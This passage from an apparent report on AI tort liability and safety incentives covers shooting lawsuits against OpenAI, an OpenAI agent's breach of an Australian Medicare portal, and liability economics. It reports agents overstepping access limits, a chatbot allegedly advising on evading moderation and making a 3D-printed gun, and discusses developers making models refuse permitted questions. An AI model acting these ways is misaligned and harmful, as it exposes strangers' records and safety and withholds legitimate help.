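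She can also argue that a manual is a poor substitute for a chatbot. A manual can't combine facts about guns with facts about a campus, and a shop assistant who heard the same questions might have become suspicious. This argument is good, but she still has to persuade a jury that refusal would more likely than not have prevented this attack. Suppose refusals would stop two attackers in every ten. If ten families sued, each over a different attack, they could all lose, because each could show only a 20% chance that a refusal would have prevented the attack.

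If OpenAI should have alerted the police, it matters much less that facts about guns are publicly available. But Joshi's main complaint would then be that OpenAI failed to report a customer, and American law seldom requires anyone to protect strangers from another person. OpenAI denies that it had such a duty. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on causation in the Florida suits.

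### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

The families in the Tumbler Ridge cases have stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home in the Canadian town, then six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and staff had discussed calling the police, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026). She then opened a second account, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

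Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman. British Columbia also sued the company, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

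OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It also argues that it had no duty to warn. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company denies having the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later did. The Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim.

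A court would have to extend *Tarasoff* to a company that has no professional relationship with its users, and perhaps to threats against nobody in particular. A general duty to report violent conversations could lead to police visits to many people who pose no danger, such as novelists and angry teenagers. A duty limited to users whom staff had already reviewed and banned as dangerous would affect far fewer people and would still cover this case.

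The families would not need to prove a special duty if ChatGPT helped create the danger. IT之家 cites a report that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs can cite these numbers, like the referrals in *Raine*, as evidence that the system kept detecting a danger.

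OpenAI's account of her last months helps its case more. The company says that after its updates in autumn 2025, she complained about the new model and wrote that she would use other AI tools. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If she planned the attack with a rival's chatbot, or without one, the families will find it harder to prove that ChatGPT's answers caused the attack.

The claim over the failure to report is also hard to prove, because the families must show what the police would have done with a report in June 2025 and that this would have prevented an attack eight months later.

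The chat records will be central to these questions. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep them sealed (Faisal, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, 2026; The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). She allowed only narrow redactions, for instance of tactical advice. The order concerns secrecy and does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

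### Dividing the blame

Even a plaintiff who proves causation may not recover full damages. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the blame. If the employee's damages are $500,000 and the jury finds her 30% responsible because she didn't read the packet, a California court would reduce her award to $350,000. Under a 2023 Florida statute, a plaintiff who bears more than half the blame normally recovers nothing, even in a product liability case.

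The victims of the shootings did nothing wrong, so the dispute in those cases is over how much of the fault to assign to the gunman. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court would not let a jury divide fault between a store with poor security and the man who shot a customer in its car park. Florida has since changed that rule for property owners. If the old rule still applies to AI companies, OpenAI couldn't reduce the damages it owes by blaming Ikner, and would have to win on duty, defect or causation instead.

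### A stranger's health records

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Suppose such an agent reads a patient's records and the agency spends a large sum finding out what it had read. Neither the patient nor the agency bought anything from the developer, so neither has a warranty. Strict product liability helps them little more, because it covers products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed, and the developer may only have been testing the agent or using it internally. Strict liability also requires injury or property damage. Australia's consumer law treats software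 as goods but has similar limits.

The victims could instead sue over the agent's unauthorised access. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had emailed thousands of Intel's staff. The Supreme Court of California found no trespass, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired them. An agent that reads records and leaves the portal working does no more damage than those emails did. The U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of unauthorised access recover the cost of investigating it if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. But it applies to people who intend the access, and perhaps nobody at the company did. The act also excludes claims for the negligent design of software.

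Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy without proving financial loss. This could help the patient, but she would have to prove that the invasion was intentional or reckless, not just careless. A company that had seen its agents break into other systems and then gave them the same access again might well be reckless.

In 1994 Australia's High Court abolished the rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), under which a reservoir's owner had to pay for flooding a neighbour's mine even though he had not been careless himself. The court left such cases to negligence, so an Australian claimant could not rely on the rule by comparing a runaway agent to the reservoir.

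Negligence is therefore the most natural claim. The victims would ask whether the developer restricted the agent's internet access, monitored it and could stop it quickly. Their main difficulty is the kind of loss they suffered. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak drove thousands of people from their homes, and the Supreme Court of California refused to compensate local businesses for the customers they lost. The agency's bill is also purely financial, and the patient may have suffered only worry. The patient would have a much stronger case if the agent had deleted her records and a hospital had then given her the wrong treatment.

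If a customer had been running the agent, the victims could consider suing the customer as well. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for agents, but the terms do not bind people who never agreed to them.

### "The AI did it"

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This applies to customers that fine-tune a model, since fine-tuning modifies it. A developer can't tell the jury that its agent entered the portal independently and that no company is therefore responsible.

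The law creates no new claim, however. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they may blame others. A developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which comes close to the argument the law forbids. Judges will have to separate evidence of what the developer could have known from the argument that the agent's independence excuses the developer. The law also does not change which kinds of loss negligence covers.

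Congress is considering going further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argue this would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

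Such a rule would fit the Medicare breach better than any existing claim, if it covers financial loss and exposed data as well as injury. It would fit the shootings poorly, because the shooters acted deliberately and a chatbot that answers their questions takes no action of its own against the victims. It might not help the firm with the corrupted accounts, which is a customer rather than a third party. The employee's position is less clear, because her employer held the subscription but she asked the question herself.

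## Would liability make alignment spending pay, in theory?

The senators who want to hold developers liable for rogue agents expect developers to do more to prevent attacks if they have to pay for the damage. The standard economic model of accidents supports this expectation, as long as developers pay for most of the harm they cause.

### The cheapest total

The model is largely the work of Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. It assumes that society wants to minimise the sum of spending on precautions and harm from the accidents that still happen. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of an accident that does 100 of harm to its victims.

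| Care taken | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is best because it costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, while high care costs another 3 and reduces it by only 2 more. If x is what a company spends on care, p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident, and h is the harm an accident would cause, then the goal is to minimise x + p(x)h. This applies the Hand formula to each extra dollar of care.

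A company that never pays for accidents has no reason to take care, unless its customers reward it for safety. Under strict liability, the company pays for both the care and the harm, so it bears the total in the last column of the table and chooses moderate care to minimize it. Under negligence, it also chooses moderate care if courts require that level, because spending 3 and owing nothing is cheaper than spending nothing and facing 15 in expected damages.

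A developer that paid for every injury would fund any alignment work that cost less than the harm it prevented, without a regulator telling it which work to do.

### Research that a court never sees

Strict liability and negligence have different effects when courts lack information. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that under strict liability a court only has to observe the harm. Under negligence it also has to calculate the best level of care and find out how much care the company took. Courts tend to leave out precautions that are hard to include in that calculation, such as research and development.

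Much alignment work is research. Suppose a developer's staff suspect that grading answers differently during training would halve how often the office assistant recommends toxic doses. Testing the idea would take six months and might fail. To win a negligence claim, the employee's lawyer would have to discover the idea and persuade a jury that it had looked promising enough to justify the cost. If the developer expects no lawyer to manage that, it loses nothing by skipping the research. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm from toxic doses whether or not it had tested the idea, so it would have a reason to try.

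Shavell adds that starting the research can weaken a company's legal position, because the first results may be evidence that a safer option existed. For example, a drug company that looks for a safer substitute and gives up is easier to sue than one that never looked. Companies may also do too much research if they can't predict how much a court will later demand.

Under negligence, a company also has no reason to consider how often it does something risky. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses the example of careful taxi drivers. They owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so their fares leave out the cost of those accidents and people take too many rides. Similarly, a developer that made its agents as safe as anyone could reasonably expect would owe nothing for the remaining accidents, whether it ran a thousand agents or a million.

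Negligence law can still reward precautions that most of an industry has not adopted. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. A federal appeals court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios at the time. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because American courts ask what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common. This gives developers a reason to adopt published tests and monitoring, but much less reason to fund research that nobody outside the company knows about.

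American product liability is also less strict than the rule in Shavell's model, because a design claim usually requires much the same information as a negligence claim. The PLD comes closer to the model because a court can judge the software by what it did.

### The uneasy case and the easy one

Shavell himself has concluded that the case for product liability is weak for many widely sold products. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that the benefits of liability largely duplicate what other institutions already provide. Customers avoid products with a reputation for hurting people, regulators set safety standards for cars and medicines, and many victims have insurance. Getting a dollar to a victim through the courts also costs, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. The paper suggests that legislatures could limit or abolish liability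 for some of these products.

The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this holds tort law to a standard of proof that probably no body of law could meet, while trusting markets and regulators on thin evidence. They also argue that lawsuits, markets and regulation work together, since a lawsuit may produce the news story that alarms customers or embarrasses a regulator. If liability were redundant, that would be an equally good reason to abolish the regulation. Their more basic objection is that an injured person should be able to hold the manufacturer accountable, which neither a fine nor a fall in sales allows. But they share some of the doubts about liability without fault, and would want impressive evidence that it adds to safety.

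The uneasy case is less persuasive for AI than for cars. Ramakrishnan calls pre-release regulation of developers "anemic", and customers can't easily tell an assistant that gives a toxic dose once in 100,000 answers from one that does so once in a million. The argument works better for everyday faults such as invented quotations, because annoyed subscribers can switch to a rival without suing.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company harms strangers. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The Australian patient whose records an AI agent might read is also a stranger to the company. The economic argument for liability is strongest in cases like hers, yet she has one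 of the weakest legal claims of anyone an AI system might harm.

### When only some of the harm costs the company money

Suppose a developer's model causes an expected $100 million of harm a year, and alignment work costing $30 million a year would halve that harm. The work would prevent $50 million of harm, so it is worth doing. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would do the work, because it would be $20 million better off.

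If the developer pays for only 40% of the harm, the same work reduces its bill from $40 million to $20 million. It would spend $30 million to save $20 million, so it does not invest. The work pays only if the developer bears more than 60% of the harm. Real developers may well bear less, because some victims never learn what went wrong, others can't prove it, and contracts cap much of what customers can claim.

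The usual remedy is to increase the damages in the cases that succeed. If a company pays for only a share q of the harm, Shavell would multiply damages by 1/q, which here is 2.5. The developer's expected bill then returns to $100 million. The alignment work would save it $50 million, so it invests.

But this works properly only if the compensated and uncompensated harms are similar. Suppose the 40% is physical injury and the other 60% is financial loss that the economic loss rule keeps out of tort. Multiplying injury awards by 2.5 would make it worthwhile for the developer to spend up to $50 million to prevent $20 million of injuries, but would still give it no reason to prevent the financial losses. For losses like the firm's, enforcing warranties would be better than raising damages for other people's injuries.

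### A disaster nobody could pay for

A multiplier also can't make a company pay more than it owns. A disaster that would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $100 million a year, the same as in the previous example. But a developer worth $100 billion could pay only a tenth of the damage, so its own expected cost is $10 million a year. Alignment work that halved the risk would save society $50 million a year but the developer only $5 million, so the developer would not spend $30 million on it. Economists call a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause judgment-proof. The problem is worse for smaller companies, since a developer worth $1 billion would expect to pay only $100,000 a year.

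Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for failures nobody can yet predict, designed his proposal around this problem. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. He would therefore have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases, to reflect the developer's risk of causing a disaster that did not happen. He wants strict liability for the basic claim. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the law makes people pay for injuries they cause even if they were careful.

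In the trillion-dollar example, the developer bears $10 million of the expected loss and can ignore the other $90 million. Suppose there is also a one-in-100 chance each year of a smaller, related accident, such as an agent escaping its controls and damaging a hospital's computers. An extra award of $9 billion after such an accident would add $90 million a year to the developer's expected costs, and the developer could pay that award, though it couldn't pay a trillion dollars.

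The award depends heavily on the yearly chance of disaster, which nobody can measure. If that chance is one in 1,000, the extra award should be $90 billion, and if it is one in 100,000, the extra award should be $900 million. Weil could fairly answer that awarding nothing also relies on an estimate, namely that the risk is zero. But a jury would have little basis for choosing among these figures.

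The U.S. Supreme Court has also made awards like this very difficult. It held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the hospital lost $10 million, a $9 billion award would be 900 times its loss. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case, and Weil's award concerns people who have not yet been harmed. He acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law falls short because it limits punitive damages and requires provable negligence.

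Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of the large one, for instance by blocking their agents from hospital networks. Weil recognises this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. This condition is right in principle, but a court would have to decide which safety measures generalise, and alignment researchers disagree about that.

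*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) discusses a rival plan by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson would multiply damages for each of several warning signs that contributed to the harm, such as an AI system deceiving its owner. A court could check for these signs without estimating the chance of a disaster, but the size of the multiplier would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Tort law or a regulator?

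Two papers consider how far courts can deal with such risks. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) examines what existing tort law means for developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help someone else cause it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives tort law an important but secondary role, mostly as a "gap-filler" until legislators set up proper regulation.

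Weil (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. A regulator has to know which precautions to require, whereas a developer facing liability can use its own better knowledge to choose them.

Weil's argument is convincing for harms that a company can afford to compensate. For larger harms, the trillion-dollar calculation is a reason to prefer a regulator, because a safety rule does not depend on the company being able to pay for a disaster. Shavell makes the same point about regulation in general.

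### Could insurers do the inspecting?

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay each claim. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk by Weil, describes insurance requirements that would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer could also charge careless developers more, which would give them a reason to spend on alignment every year instead of only after an accident.

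This assumes that the insurer can tell who is careful. If it can't, a fully insured developer has less reason to take care, and Shavell notes that insurers in this position typically sell only partial cover. A fire insurer can check whether a warehouse has sprinklers, but to set a fair premium for a frontier model, an insurer would need access to training records and reliable tests of alignment, and current tests are still imperfect.

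Insurance could also cover only part of a very large loss. A $50 billion policy would raise the sum available after the trillion-dollar disaster from $100 billion to $150 billion. At a fair price, it would cost $5 million a year, raising the developer's expected cost from $10 million to $15 million, still far below $100 million. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

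Nuclear power offers a mixed precedent for requiring insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American plant operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident at any plant. In return, the act caps their liability. A similar deal for AI would bring back the gap that insurance was supposed to close, because developers would not be liable for harm above the cap. Insurance requirements could also shut out small developers. Dickinson warns that rules written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies that already dominate it.

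### Cheaper ways to avoid paying

A developer facing liability will look for the cheapest way to reduce its bill, which may not be alignment. Suppose it could also halve the $100 million of harm by refusing most medical and financial questions. Users would lose $60 million worth of help, but few would cancel, so the developer would lose only $5 million in subscriptions. Refusing would leave it $45 million better off, compared with $20 million for the alignment work. Society would be $10 million worse off, because the lost help is worth more than the $50 million of harm avoided. Competition limits this problem, because users can move to a more helpful assistant, but if every developer faces the same liability, they may all refuse the same questions.

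Strict liability could also drive useful products off the market. Suppose a medical feature causes $10 million of harm and provides $40 million of benefits, much of it to people who use a free version. If the developer earns only $8 million from the feature, strict liability makes it unprofitable, and society loses $30 million in net benefits if it is withdrawn. Under negligence, a careful developer could keep offering it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason, which is the reverse of Shavell's worry about the taxis. Which of them is right about a given AI product depends on whether its benefits to people who don't pay for it exceed its harm to people who can't sue.

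Liability may also treat new products more harshly than old ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that a product can be safer overall and still introduce new kinds of risk, so a bias against novel risks would discourage such products. An assistant that caused ten dosing errors could lead to up to ten lawsuits, even if it had prevented a hundred others.

For alignment, the most important objection to liability is that the threat of lawsuits can make developers less willing to investigate and disclose poorly understood risks. Ramakrishnan expects this to happen and finds it especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover those risks. He concludes that regulators or neutral experts must check that developers are investigating properly.

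Strict liability would reduce this problem but not remove it. Ignorance would not be a defence, so a developer could save money only by finding the fault. But a study showing that a model causes a certain kind of injury would still help victims prove causation, and a memo about a known danger would help them win punitive damages. Weil's plan depends on both strict liability and punitive damages, so it would strengthen both the incentive to do research and the incentive to keep quiet about it.

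Liability may also give an advantage to developers that courts can't easily reach. An American plaintiff could win a judgment against a foreign company and still have trouble collecting it, and an anonymous group that publishes model weights may have no assets to collect. If American developers raised their prices to cover damages, some customers would switch to these developers' models. This is a good reason to hold deployers liable as well, since a company that builds a medical app on a foreign model would then have to pay for that model's mistakes. Deployer liability still wouldn't cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

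### Protection for companies that follow the rules

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a set standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for AI developers. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that choose to take part, and certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. This would go well beyond the usual American rule, which treats obeying a safety regulation as evidence, but not conclusive proof, that a product is not defective.

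Certification could weaken developers' incentive not to investigate dangers, if the certifier required them to look and the results could not then be used to sue them over misuse. It would also give developers a predictable standard, so they would have less reason to make their systems refuse questions out of fear of a jury.

The safe harbour gives a certified developer less reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose the developer finds a new measure against misuse that costs $10 million and would prevent $25 million of harm. Under full liability it would adopt the measure, but behind the safe harbour it would save nothing by doing so until the certifier updated the standard. Alignment methods change quickly, so the standard would often be out of date. Developers would also choose and presumably pay their certifiers, which might compete by being lenient unless the government was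 willing to withdraw their authority. A limited safe harbour, for instance one that blocked punitive damages but still made developers compensate victims, would preserve more of the incentive.

### Suing before the disaster

Damages come after harm, so they don't help someone who thinks the first disaster could be too severe to recover from. In November 2026 Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, seeking a court order to stop further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs cite the agents that broke into other organisations' systems and the companies' own warnings. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

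The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek a court order against unlawful or unfair business practices but doesn't let them seek damages. They don't have to wait for a catastrophe, but they must have lost money or property themselves. The Supreme Court of California made this easier to show in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), by holding that an organisation can count resources it diverted to respond to the practice as such a loss. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about this kind of lawsuit in September, before the nonprofits filed theirs.

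Courts often prefer to make a company pay for harm than to shut it down. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours sued over dust and vibration from a cement plant near Albany, and New York's highest court let the plant keep running if it paid them permanent damages. The nonprofits' best answer is that nobody could pay for the disasters they fear. But the judge would have to decide how likely those disasters are and what users would lose if development stopped. An order against five companies would also leave every other developer free to continue.

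## What does liability do to safety spending in practice?

Economists have tested the theory of liability on manufacturers, medical device companies and aircraft makers, which have faced lawsuits in the United States for decades. Companies rarely report safety spending separately, so economists measure research budgets, patents, new products or accidents instead. The results suggest that moderate liability encourages research, but that liability out of proportion to a product's profits can drive companies out of a market.

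In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, measuring liability by what each company paid for liability insurance. Average liability costs raised research intensity (research spending relative to a company's size) by 15%, but very high costs reduced it. The effect was stronger for product research than for research on production methods, which fits the idea that companies were trying to avoid injuring customers.

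But a company that develops risky new products may have both a large research budget and a large insurance bill, so the bill may not have caused the research spending. The budgets also covered all research, not just safety research, so a 15% rise at an AI developer could go entirely into making its models more capable.

### The jaw implant and the plastic supplier

Medical implant makers are the closest parallel to companies that build on someone else's AI model. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants, and many suppliers stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

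In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They found that implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, even excluding jaw and breast implants. American companies' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no role in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

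The economists estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries that some of those devices would have caused. They expect the same wherever a large company supplies many industries and some of its customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued, and they name AI as an example. A developer that earns little from medical start-ups could stop selling them access to its model. Unlike the implant makers, the start-ups could switch to an open model, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

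Liability can also encourage safety by leading customers to demand safer products. In earlier research, the same economists found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Their explanation is that doctors who may be sued want safer equipment. Deployers that may be sued could similarly want better-aligned models.

### Seven years of waiting

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. When a company faced mass litigation over one type of device, it became about 40% less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device of that type. The drop lasted until the litigation ended, which took about seven years on average. Competitors' applications for the same type of device fell by about half as much. Applications for other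 types of device did not fall, and those for the affected type recovered from about the second year after the litigation.

The companies filed more safety-related patents while the suits lasted, though not afterwards. Devices introduced during and after the suits also had fewer reported deaths and injuries, but the economists did not know how many patients used each device.

Legal caution seems to explain part of the delay, since plaintiffs can sometimes use a redesign as evidence. An AI developer has less to gain by waiting, because millions of people keep using its model while the case is pending, and a known fault could produce new claims every day.

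The same study separates the effects of liability from those of regulation better than most. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that devices that passed the FDA's strictest review were exempt from many state liability claims. Suits over those devices then fell relative to suits over other high-risk devices. Galasso and Luo used that change to check their main result and again found that litigation held back new products. No American regulator approves chatbots this way, so their developers have no comparable protection.

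Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device file many of their reports of malfunctions and injuries in a database hidden from the public. The study also found that the more public reports a device had, the more likely its maker was to face litigation, while the 5.8 million hidden reports had no such effect. An AI developer could conclude that publishing its own models' failures would make lawsuits more likely.

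### Planes, vaccines and cars

In 1994 Congress barred most product liability claims over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making small planes because of lawsuits, soon started again. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study owners and pilots. A manufacturer can do little about the design of a plane that is about to turn 18, so a sudden change at that age probably comes from the people who fly it. Once owners and pilots could no longer sue the manufacturer, they flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to the final estimate given in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

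This is good evidence that liability can make users less careful, but it is not evidence about manufacturers' safety spending, which the method is designed to hold constant. The effect on chatbot users is probably smaller, because the employee with the bad back could not inspect a model the way a pilot can have an engine inspected, and she probably did not know whether she could sue.

In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) found that small-plane manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, to which they attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes. People kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by an estimated 25% to 35%. Some people bought homebuilt planes, which are more dangerous. High interest rates and a recession also hurt sales in those years, so liability may not explain the whole fall. The homebuilt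 planes are the closer parallel to AI, because people can put together their own assistants from downloaded models. The ageing fleet is a poor parallel, because a developer can replace an old chatbot for everyone overnight.

Vaccine makers also left the market in the 1970s and 1980s, probably because they earned too little from vaccines to justify the risk of lawsuits. In 1986 Congress created a fund for injured children and shielded the makers from many claims. The economist Amy Finkelstein found in 2004 that this and two other policies led to 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies increased demand for vaccines, so her figure does not isolate the effect of liability.

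The effect of liability on car safety is even harder to isolate, because federal standards and lawsuits both expanded from the 1960s. In case studies published in 1991, the policy scholar John Graham concluded that regulation, consumer demand and professional responsibility would have been enough to produce the improvements he examined, though lawsuits seemed to have sped up one or two. AI developers face less safety regulation than carmakers did, which leaves more room for lawsuits to improve safety.

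### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Character Technologies and OpenAI both changed their chatbots soon after families sued them, but they were under other kinds of pressure too.

| Date | Change | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a pop-up with a suicide helpline and clearer reminders that its characters are not real | Megan Garcia sues on 22 October |
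| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s | Two Texas families sue on 9 December; Texas opens an investigation |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines sue on 26 August; the Federal Trade Commission begins an inquiry into chatbots and children |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT to respond better to people in crisis | The same suit and inquiry |
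| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | California passes a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning AI companions for minors |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Seven more suits in November 2025 |

The lawsuits are the most likely cause of the earliest changes, since Character.AI acted within days of each one. Its ban on open-ended chats for minors, a much more drastic step, came a year after Garcia sued. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban.

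The withdrawal of GPT-4o is even weaker evidence. OpenAI first replaced the model on 7 August 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued, and brought it back for paying users within days because they protested. When OpenAI withdrew it again in 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The suits gave OpenAI another reason to retire the model, but a company might well retire a product with so few users even if nobody had sued.

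Meta offers a rough comparison. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within about two weeks, the company announced new limits on what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers. The Reuters story and the angry reaction in Congress were the immediate cause, not a lawsuit over a chatbot injury, although Meta was already fighting many suits over social media.

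These causes also reinforce each other. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and reporters took many details from the families' complaints. It may be impossible to work out how much the lawsuits would have achieved alone.

Some evidence suggests that the changes helped. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI designed that test itself, and Bernard and Hendrix note that the recent state complaints describe some of its guardrails as easy to get around. Stan (2026) counted more than 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June 2026 in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, and the number has grown since. That growth is a poor measure of whether the changes worked, because many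 of the suits concern conversations that took place before the changes.

### Refusals, disclaimers and silence

Character.AI's ban resembles the polymer suppliers' withdrawal from implants because it removed a danger by withdrawing the product, including from teenagers who were using it harmlessly.

There is less evidence of other defensive changes. OpenAI trained GPT-5, launched in August 2025, to give safe partial answers where it could instead of flatly refusing. In October, less than two months after the Raines sued, Altman announced that ChatGPT would relax some restrictions for adults. Medical disclaimers had almost disappeared from the answers of the 2025 models that Sharma and colleagues tested, although most of the suits over health advice came later.

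Companies still publish evidence of risk. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It published the figure even though plaintiffs could quote it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing effort at Anthropic to investigate unwanted behaviour in its models and explain the causes publicly. But outsiders cannot count the studies that companies cancelled or withheld, so continued publication does not rule out an incentive to keep quiet.

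### Insurers back away

Many insurers have started excluding AI from their policies instead of charging careless companies more. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or completed work. If a company built a medical app on a model and its policy included the widest exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay for a patient's overdose.

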